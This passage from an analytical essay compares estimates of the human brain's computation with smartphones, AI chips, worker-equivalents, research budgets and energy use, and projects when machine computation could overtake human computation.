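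An upper limit can't be used as the weight for a brain, because the real figure could be anywhere below it. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum. If this held for the whole brain, Sandberg's limit would fall to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, close to the range estimated by counting spikes.

### Counting messages

Computers and brains both use much of their time and energy moving information around, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares how fast they do this. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links a computer follows each second in a test where it searches a huge random network. A brain can't take the test, so AI Impacts estimated its score by treating synapses as links and counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1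 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record for a computer in late 2014 was 2.3 × 10¹³, near the bottom of that range.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate isn't very independent of the spike count, although AI Impacts regards it as a relatively independent check on other methods. Both it and Carlsmith's estimate multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate. They differ only in the multiplier, which is about 590 FLOP per spike here and 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's. The multiplier is the weakest step because it comes from the design of supercomputers, not the brain. Chips have gained speed faster than memory has, and repeating the test on machines that do more arithmetic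 for each link they follow would give a higher number of FLOP/s for the same brain.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is the computation needed if all 86 billion neurons fired 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest their recovery time permits, and each firing took 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. At Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same multiplication gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The published figure is thus a peak speed, like the one on a chip's datasheet, though a chip, unlike a brain, can approach its peak on suitable work. A second calculation in the paper, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

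Other papers simply choose a number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It says the question has "no canonical answer" and treats the brain as a convenient reference unit. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith. Agreement among papers like these adds little evidence, because they rely on the same older reviews.

### Enough for what?

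Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He also gives a median near 10¹⁵ for one type of brain model, the type that his spike count fits best. He denies that either figure is "the FLOP/s equivalent" of the brain, and explains why with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river, but can only study a steel one, might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough. But a cleverer design might need far fewer, and no number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge until you say what the bricks are supposed to achieve.

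One way to convert a brain into smartphones is to ask how much computation would be enough to do everything the brain does. An estimate based on the brain itself gives a sufficient amount, but the minimum may be much lower. Moravec allows 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he admits is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

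The computation needed to reproduce the brain's internal workings is a different quantity. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a reproduction an emulation, and call a model that only has to give the same outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or report that there was none. The computation needed for emulation depends entirely on the level of detail, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³.

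Finally, the brain performs no FLOP/s in the literal sense, because neurons don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that the exact timing of a signal or the chemicals around a neuron can matter, and that brain operations and computer operations are hard to translate into each other.

In one more version, Carlsmith considers how much computation a system would need if real engineers had to be able to create it. Forecasters may care most about this version, since hardware contributes nothing without software. Creating the software also takes computation. In an example he cites, an image-recognition network uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took 10¹⁹, a billion times more.

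The choice of brain weight affects what the combined total means. With a weight of 10¹⁵, the human term is the amount of hardware that would probably be enough to replace everyone if the right programs existed, not the amount of computation people are doing.

### From brains to phones

The number of phones equivalent to one brain is the brain's estimated speed, in operations per second, divided by the speed of one phone. Apple rated the AI processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, or 3.5 × 10¹³. The table divides the estimates above by this rating.

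| Estimate of the brain weight | Operations per second | Phones per brain |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of the spike count | 10¹³ | 0.3 |
| Moravec, retina scaled up | 10¹⁴ | 3 |
| Carlsmith, median for one type of model | 10¹⁵ | 29 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | 290 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 290 to 8,600 |
| AI Impacts, median of collected estimates | 10¹⁸ | 29,000 |
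| Kurzweil, with interactions between signals | 10¹⁹ | 290,000 |
| Sandberg, energy ceiling | 1.6 × 10²² | 460 million |

In 2018 Wheatley calculated that a brain was equivalent to 7,360 iPhones. He assumed that simulating a brain takes 36.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure he gave no derivation for, and divided that by the 5 × 10¹² operations per second of the A12, Apple's newest chip at the time. (The 61,000 phones mentioned earlier are based on the previous chip, which was about eight times slower.) Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ would have given 200 phones. With the 2023 phone, Wheatley's estimate would give about 1,050. The choice between the two brain estimates therefore changes the result by a factor of 37, compared with a factor of 7 for five years of progress in phones.

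Wheatley extrapolated his result with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power at regular intervals. If power doubled every 18 months, one phone would match a brain in January 2038. He noted that chip parts can't become smaller than atoms, so progress might stop while it still takes about eight phones to match a brain.

If phones have kept improving at the pace of 2018 to 2023, a top model of 2026 performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A brain would then equal 0.09 of these phones if it performs 10¹³ operations per second, 9 at 10¹⁵ and 9,000 at 10¹⁸. The phone speed is an extrapolation, and some of the earlier growth may have come from quoting speeds at lower precision. The average phone in use is much slower. If it performs 10 trillion operations per second, as assumed earlier, a brain at 10¹⁵ equals 100 average phones.

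The number of phones depends on numerical precision, because manufacturers usually quote the speed of AI processors at about 8 bits. If a phone's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 20 times slower, the ratio used earlier for AI chips, then a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second equals 570 of the 2023 phones instead of 29. Carlsmith doesn't specify a precision for his estimates. He compares them with a graphics processor that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and a supercomputer that runs at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. There is some support for using low precision. Moravec allowed only one byte for the strength of a synapse, and a reader of the AI Impacts page suggested that the brain is closer to an 8-bit processor than to a 64-bit one.

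Phones also fall short of their peak speed, partly because they have no fan and soon get hot. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that even a data-centre chip must work on each matrix multiplication for about 100 microseconds to use its circuits well. A language model does perhaps 200 of these in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and limits it to about 50 tokens per second in any one text.

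Memory changes the conversion more than any of this. Moravec estimates that a brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes. If a phone has 8 gigabytes of working memory, 29 phones have 232 gigabytes, and holding one brain would take 12,500 phones. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming enough memory to keep the processors busy, but people who simulate brains run into it early. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, couldn't store the strengths of all the synapses and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors, not raw speed, are now the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains.

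### From phones back to people

Even if a brain equals 29 phones in total computation, a phone does far more arithmetic than a twenty-ninth of a person. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) presents an index of computing speed that starts with people working by hand. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds scores one unit. By 2006, computers had reached about 2 trillion units.

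Chipmakers normally count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the 2023 phone does 1.75 × 10¹³ pairs of them per second. A person needs 87 seconds for one pair, so the phone matches 1.5 × 10¹⁵ people. Since a five-digit number doesn't fit into 8 bits, the phone has to break each calculation into smaller ones. If that makes it 20 times slower, it still matches about 8 × 10¹³ people, nearly 10,000 times the world's population.

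Simple tools barely affect this gap. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. He estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone working by hand.

Moravec was aware of the discrepancy. He rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but wrote that a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation is less than a millionth of one MIPS. The gap is even larger on Nordhaus's index, where a one-MIPS computer, the VAX-11/780, equals 150 million people with pencils. A brain with Moravec's rating would therefore equal 1.5 × 10¹⁶ people with pencils, even though each of those people has such a brain.

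People can't redirect their neurons from one task to another. The circuits that recognise a face in a fraction of a second can't be used for long division, so a brain resembles a single-task chip. Similarly, Deep Blue's chess processors did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, but its general-purpose speed was only 1,000 MIPS. Consistently applying Naik's argument for excluding single-task chips would mean excluding most of the brain as well.

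### Ten bits per second

Another way to compare people with machines is to measure their output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how much information people's behaviour contains. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

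Other skills give similar results. One competitor set a record by studying a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. Record holders have managed 5 bits per second when memorising binary digits and 18 when memorising a shuffled pack of cards. Speech is faster, at 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The senses deliver about a billion bits per second, but nearly all of that information has no effect on what the person does.

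These low rates apply to deliberate behaviour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 review, reports an objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that the rates leave out the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei found the argument for low rates convincing for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

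Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compared the computation and communication rates of a person and a desktop computer. He put a person at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on an estimate for a full brain simulation, and about 100 bits per second. He put the computer at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and 10⁹ bits per second. Lawrence divided computation by communication, getting 10¹⁶ for the person and 10 for the computer, and argued that people can share only a tiny fraction of what they compute. His figures also yield two contradictory exchange rates, because one person equals 100 million desktops in computation but it takes 10 million people to equal one desktop in communication.

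Bits per second would be a poor weight for converting brains into smartphones in any case. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how quickly a person settles which of several possible outcomes will happen. It leaves out the thinking needed to choose well. A chess player who picks one of about 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, whether the move took a second or half an hour. A home network does no thinking, but one that carries 100 megabits per second has the output of 10 million people by this measure.

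### One rate or many

Adding human and machine computation together requires one fixed conversion rate for a brain, but the comparisons above vary with the task by far more than the uncertainty about neurons. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a language model writes a single text about 20 times as fast as a person, while computers multiply at least ten billion times as fast. At the rate for hand arithmetic, 53 VAX computers from the late 1970s could match all 8 billion people alive today. At 10¹⁵ operations per brain, the same 53 machines equal about 0.00000005 of a person.

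Better neuroscience might show how much computation is enough to do what a brain does, but it would not reconcile these rates, because a forecaster would still have to decide which of a machine's operations count as that kind of work. Using 10¹⁵ for every operation treats a payroll program's operations as equivalent to those needed to see, talk and reason. Using the arithmetic rate for everything gives human computation almost no value, whatever the task.

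A brain's weight can be based on work done, cost or energy instead of neurons, but it still depends on which tasks are chosen. For technological progress, the relevant tasks are those that make up research, and they change over time. Before electronic computers, scientists employed people to do long calculations by hand. Machines then took over the calculations, and the people moved on to work that machines could not do. A series with one constant brain weight therefore can't be right for research in both 1940 and 1980.

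## Weighting by work done, cost or energy

People and machines both do work, cost money and use energy, so a forecaster can compare them on any of these without counting operations in a brain. Each comparison still implies a brain weight, the number of operations per second that one person counts as. If a set of chips equals a million people on the chosen measure, the brain weight is a millionth of the chips' operations per second. This weight changes whenever models, prices or chips change, which currently happens every few months.

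### Tokens per working day

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much human work OpenAI's hardware could do. The result is a number of worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that yields as much work as one person, on tasks the AI can do. The calculation is a single division:

worker-equivalents = tokens the AI processes per day ÷ tokens a person processes per day

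They estimated the AI's daily tokens in two ways. Based on press reports, they thought OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 480,000 of them to run models, with the rest going to training and experiments. If the chips reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, those 480,000 can do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, that is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

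A person's tokens are harder to count. Counting only spoken and written words would leave out most of a person's thinking, so the post uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, but their relative worth depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but on METR's software tasks it uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a person's working day is worth 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI has the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

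The final estimate, which combines both rates, has a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The post's one-line abstract gives "tens of millions", which is hard to reconcile with that median. Most of the uncertainty comes from the figures for a person's day, which differ by a factor of 33, while the two estimates of OpenAI's output roughly agree. Thinking speed matters less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies 600 words a minute for a person. Using that rate would lower the 80 million to 50 million.

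Tokens are also a poor unit of work, because AI agents read much more than they write and read the same text repeatedly. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the platform OpenRouter in August, compared with 1.4 trillion for people using models directly. But more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were text the model had already processed and stored. Without those tokens, the agents' total is at most 1.1 trillion.

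Estimates of the tokens in a day's work can change suddenly. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally assumed 140 million tokens per eight-hour day. After a reader pointed to data on real use of the model Opus 4.7, the author cut this to about 10 million. For OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens, the correction would raise the equivalent number of workers from 140,000 to 1.9 million.

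Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million workers with the older method of dividing total computation by an estimate of one brain's computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day equals about 100,000 people working around the clock. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is only 70 times smaller. Assuming an eight-hour day raises the figure to 350,000 workers, which narrows the gap to a factor of 20.

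The estimate of seven million workers also implies a brain weight of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s during working hours, half of Moravec's figure from the retina. The ends of the 90 percent interval imply weights of 10¹² and 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Measuring work instead of neurons still leaves the weight uncertain by a factor of 750, though this is less than the spread of the brain estimates.

### Eight million workers from four million chips

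Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, converted chips into workers through prices. In METR's data, about $80 spent on running models did 13 hours of expert work, or roughly $6 per hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so half an hour on an H100 equals one hour of expert work on tasks the models can already do. Milkweed put the world's supply at 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran models full time, they would do 8 million hours of expert work every hour. The world has about 1 billion knowledge workers, so even if AI could do every office job, these chips would have added only about 1 percent to the knowledge workforce.

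The comparison understates the machines' contribution because chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Eight million hours of work per hour is therefore the output of 34 million full-time employees, or 3.4 percent of the human workforce.

The price of an H100-hour introduces a larger error. At $12 an hour, rental income would cover a chip's $25,000 purchase price in three months, so Amazon's rate was probably far above the cost of the hardware. If an H100-hour cost $3, the same $6 would pay for two hours instead of half an hour, and the world's chips would equal a quarter as many workers. The $6 may also include the AI company's profit. If it does, an hour of expert work needs less chip time than $6 would buy, which raises the number of workers and partly offsets the first error. The size of the offset depends on the profit margin.

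Milkweed expected the AI workforce to grow from 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026 and 100 percent in 2027, if the cost of running a model kept falling tenfold a year. Growth in the stock of chips may have been enough for the rise to 10 percent, even with no fall in that cost. Milkweed's original conversion turns the 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 into 80 to 100 million workers, or 8 to 10 percent of knowledge workers. Correcting for the length of the working week raises this to between 340 and 420 million workers.

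Similar totals can come from counting different things. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million AI workers, almost the same as Epoch AI's 7 million, but it covers the whole world in early 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate covers one company in 2025. The site defines a worker as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens, regardless of how much work it gets done. If a better model finished the same job with half the tokens, the number of workers would stay the same.

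### What happens when the model changes

These ratios hold only for tasks the AI can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

This limits what a forecaster can do with worker-equivalents. Whitfill, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the formula for adding them to people:

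effective labour = human researchers + effective inference compute ÷ compute needed to run one AI

(Inference means running a finished model, and "effective" means adjusted for better software.) Whitfill presents this as the case of perfect substitution, in which the AI is good enough to take a researcher's place. Until then, the sum can be badly wrong. Suppose chips could do as much debugging as 8 million people, but the world has only enough debugging for 1 million. The capacity equivalent to the other 7 million workers would go unused, and it couldn't be moved to other jobs as people could.

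The number of workers per chip also depends on which model the chips run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 to the end of 2027. They started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many. These figures count only hours worked, so a failed attempt counts as much as a successful one of the same length.

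The conversion changes over time, even for work of constant quality. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of this fall comes from hardware better suited to the work. The growth rates given earlier for agentic capacity and peak speed imply that each operation corresponded to nearly 1.8 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year before.

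A made-up example shows how this affects a series. A company has 1,000 chips and a model that can debug software. Each chip does the debugging of two people, so the company has 2,000 worker-equivalents. A year later it has the same chips and a new model that debugs with a tenth of the computation. The new model can also design experiments, but needs two chips to match one person. The company's AI workforce has grown tenfold, to 20,000 worker-equivalents, if measured by debugging, but has shrunk by three quarters, to 500, if measured by the hardest task its model can do.

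One remedy is to fix a basket of tasks and measure every model on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a similar proposal, to choose tasks that people regularly do at work and keep testing new models on them. But a fixed basket can distort measured growth when a model can do only part of it. Suppose half the hours in the basket are debugging and half are experiment design. The old model can do only one of these, so it can't complete the basket with any number of chips. The company's measured total then goes from zero to about 980 worker-equivalents in a year, mostly because of the choice of basket.

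Statisticians face a similar problem with consumer prices, since nobody bought smartphones in 1990, and they solve it by regularly updating the basket of goods and linking the results. A forecaster could measure each year's growth only on tasks that both the old and the new model can do, weight the tasks by the hours people spend on them, and multiply the yearly growth factors together. In the example, the first factor is ten, from debugging alone, and experiment design enters the basket the following year. This method gives a usable growth rate, but it adds nothing to the series when machines first learn to do a new kind of work, which is the moment that matters most to a forecaster watching for faster technological progress.

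### The machines' share of the budget

Prices already combine very different tasks into one number. In *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, a forum post, the author wanted a trend line for how much of the work in AI research computers do, starting with calculators. Counting tasks seemed unreliable because the list changes. Designing an AI system might require solving many integrals at one time and none a few years later. The author therefore considered the share of the research budget that goes on computing:

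machines' share = spending on computing ÷ (spending on computing + spending on people)

The author then objected that a budget alone does not show how much work has moved to machines. If a laboratory pays its staff $900,000 and spends $100,000 on computing, the machines' share of the budget is 10 percent. If the price of computing halves and the machines go on doing the same tasks, their share falls to about 5 percent. If the laboratory then gives them a job that cost $100,000 in salaries and now costs $60,000 in computing, their share rises to 12 percent. Technological improvement caused both the fall and the rise.

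A cost share also undervalues machines where they are most useful. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer would cost $50 to $100. Cost weighting therefore counts GPT-5's debugging as 1 to 20 percent of the same work done by an engineer.

One reply in the thread suggested a simple model. A producer makes a quantity G of some good from two inputs, and in this case X can be computing and Y labour:

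G = Xᵃ · Yᵇ

The exponents a and b say how strongly output responds to each input. One percent more computing raises output by about a percent. If the good sells at price g, and the inputs cost x and y per unit, the producer chooses X and Y to maximise profit:

profit = g · Xᵃ · Yᵇ − x · X − y · Y

The reply stops there, but the solution takes only a few lines. The producer buys computing until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

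g · a · Xᵃ⁻¹ · Yᵇ = x

Multiplying both sides by X turns the right side into total spending on computing, xX, and the left side into a · gG, a fixed fraction of revenue. In the same way, spending on labour is b · gG. The machines' share of costs is therefore

xX ÷ (xX + yY) = a ÷ (a + b)

The price of computing has dropped out. (Profit has a maximum only if a + b is less than 1, but a laboratory that spends a fixed budget as well as it can ends up with the same share for any positive a and b.)

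A laboratory with a budget of $1 million, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 spends $100,000 on computing. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the laboratory still spends $100,000, gets a hundred times as much computing, and produces 58 percent more research. The machines' share is 10 percent before and after. It would change only if a or b did, for instance because machines had taken over some of the researchers' tasks. This is an advantage of the measure, since falling prices no longer hide a change in how work is divided between researchers and machines. But because the weight stays the same when computation grows a hundredfold, it can't be used in a total meant to track that growth.

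The result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and there is some evidence that the share moves. Another reply recommended tracking how much of the economy goes into computing, and Epoch AI has since found that investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026. On the rough assumption that wages make up 55 percent of output, the machines' share of combined spending on wages and computing rose from 1.3 to 2.5 percent. The same increase could result from companies handing machines more tasks, buying more computing because it was cheap, or building data centres ahead of demand.

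The answer also depends heavily on whose budget is counted. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If it had 10,000 employees who cost a million dollars each, machines would account for 80 percent of its combined spending on machines and employees. But that spending includes the computing Anthropic uses to serve its customers, so the 80 percent is weak evidence of how much machines contribute to its research.

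Other people in the thread tried to avoid using prices. One proposed asking researchers how much longer their work would take with a slide rule, but someone objected that for AI research the answer was "infinity". Another compared the question to asking how much of the driving a car's tyres do and how much its transmission does, when the car needs both.

### Brains and data centres in watts

The same post also suggested comparing the energy that computers and brains consume. Energy has a physical unit that never changes, and the brain's energy consumption is much better known than its computation. At 20 watts each, 8.3 billion brains use 166 gigawatts. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. By this measure, machines make up a quarter of the total.

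The 485 terawatt-hours come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports growth of 17 percent in 2025, which fits the 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 in its *Energy demand from AI*. This shows only that the agency's figures are consistent with each other. The agency relies on a model of server shipments and warns of substantial uncertainty even about present consumption. An error of up to 20 percent in either direction would put the machines' share between 21 and 29 percent. The agency expects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would raise the share to about 40 percent if the human population stayed the same.

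The machines' share depends more on what is counted than on errors in the electricity figure. The figure for data centres includes power for cooling, whereas the 20 watts for a brain exclude the body that keeps it alive. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, and using that figure instead lowers the machines' share to 6 percent. The share is also about 6 percent if only AI chips are counted against the 166 gigawatts used by brains, since The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Neither calculation includes phones or personal computers.

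A more basic problem is that energy measures what computation consumes, not how much computation gets done. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, those data centres would have completed at least 15 times as many. But many users moved to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. The electricity figures can't separate the gain in efficiency from the shift to more demanding tasks. Electricity use would also have risen by the same amount if the data centres had just added more of their old chips.

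Comparing energy use also implies a weight for each human brain, in operations per second. If 15 million H100-equivalents draw 10 gigawatts, each uses about 670 watts, so the 20 watts that run a brain would run 3 percent of an H100. That is 6 × 10¹³ operations per second at 8-bit precision, which is close to the weight implied by Epoch AI's 7 million workers, but only by coincidence. If next year's chips did twice as many operations per watt, the energy method would double the weight of every brain, even though brains had not changed.

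## Adding the two and seeing which choice decides the result

Calculating the combined total for a date requires a population, a brain weight and a machine count. World population was about 5.0 billion in 1986, 6.7 billion in 2007, 7.4 billion in 2015 and 8.3 billion in 2026. Brain weights of 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations per second cover the range Carlsmith derived from counting spikes. With a brain weight of 10¹⁵, the human term in 2026 is 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

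The machine counts for 1986 and 2007 are from Hilbert and López's inventory. For 2015, the table uses 5.5 × 10²⁰, the geometric midpoint of AI Impacts' range. For 2026, it uses a round 10²³, the earlier projection for AI chips plus a small allowance for phones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies a similar number. It estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and expects the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring its capacity to 1.2 × 10²³. Not all of these chips are running, because data centres take one or two quarters to install them.

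| End of year | Machines, operations per second | Total at 10¹³ per brain (machine share) | Total at 10¹⁵ per brain (machine share) | Total at 10¹⁷ per brain (machine share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10²² (1 in 70 million) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ (1 in 7 billion) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (1 in 700 billion) |
| 2007 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6.7 × 10²² (0.3%) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ (0.003%) | 6.7 × 10²⁶ (0.00003%) |
| 2015 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.5 × 10²² (0.7%) | 7.4 × 10²⁴ (0.007%) | 7.4 × 10²⁶ (0.00007%) |
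| 2026 | 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ (55%) | 8.4 × 10²⁴ (1.2%) | 8.3 × 10²⁶ (0.012%) |

In 2026, machines supply either most of the world's computation or about one part in 8,000 of it, depending on the weight given to each human brain. Uncertainty about the number of chips matters far less, since it changes the total for machines by at most a factor of two.

Numerical precision affects the result more than the number of chips does. The 2026 count is in 8-bit operations, and dividing it by 20 to get 32-bit operations lowers the machine share from 55 to 6 percent at a brain weight of 10¹³ FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* lists an H100 at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit operations and 6 × 10¹³ for 64-bit. At a brain weight of 10¹⁵, the same chip counts as four brains at 8 bits but only 6 percent of one at 64 bits.

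*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) gives a rough, independent estimate of machine computation that is lower. It multiplies 10 to 100 billion processors by 10 to 100 billion operations per second each, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second for all the world's computers. The speed assumed for each processor is reasonable for an ordinary one, but an H100 is at least 20,000 times as fast, and by the end of 2025 AI chips alone exceeded 10²² operations per second.

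Lloyd and Reilly's figures for the brain vary much more, because they depend on what counts as an operation. The brain performs a few trillion operations per second if only the information in its spikes counts, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ if every firing of a neuron or synapse counts, and about 10¹⁹ if every release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule (the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse) counts.

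### How far the brain weight moves the crossover

The crossover date is the date at which machines supply half of the combined total. If the population stays the same and the machine stock keeps doubling at regular intervals, the two terms are equal when

people × brain weight = machines today × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)

Solving for the number of years gives

years = doubling time × log₂(people × brain weight ÷ machines today)

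At a brain weight of 10¹⁵, the human term is 83 times the machine term, so the machine term must double 6.4 times to equal it. Each tenfold increase in the brain weight multiplies this ratio by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings because 10 is about 2 to the power of 3.3.

The peak capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling every 8.7 months. At this rate, each tenfold change in the brain weight moves the crossover by 2.4 years. The next table shows the crossover dates for this and other growth rates, assuming population grows 1 percent a year.

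| Brain weight | Machines grow 3.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 1.86-fold | Spending on chips stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2034 | 2036 | 2041 | 2058 |

The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's average since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The 1.86-fold rate is how fast the computing capacity of application-specific chips grew between 1986 and 2007. In the last column, buyers spend the same amount every year and get 30 percent more computing for it than the year before, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI chips have become more cost-effective. The column does not account for scrapped chips.

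The growth rate matters about as much as the brain weight here. With a brain weight of 10¹⁵, changing the growth assumption moves the crossover from 2030 to 2040. At 2.6-fold growth, changing the brain weight from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ moves the crossover from 2026 to 2036.

The faster columns become less believable in later years. If each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, spending must double every year for machine computing to grow 2.6-fold annually. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Five doublings would bring it to about $32 trillion in 2031, more than a quarter of today's world output, and ten to roughly nine times today's world output in 2036. A crossover in 2031 at a brain weight of 10¹⁵ therefore requires an economic transformation first, and one in 2036 at 10¹⁷ is not credible without much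 cheaper chips or an enormously larger economy. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If that growth slows after 2027, the crossover at 10¹⁵ would probably come in the second half of the 2030s.

The same formula converts other disagreements into time. At 2.6-fold growth:

- Doubling the machine count brings the crossover forward by about nine months.
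- Adding 5 × 10²² operations per second for smartphones, the top of the earlier estimate, brings it forward by five months.
- A population figure that is 10 percent too low makes the date about five weeks too early.
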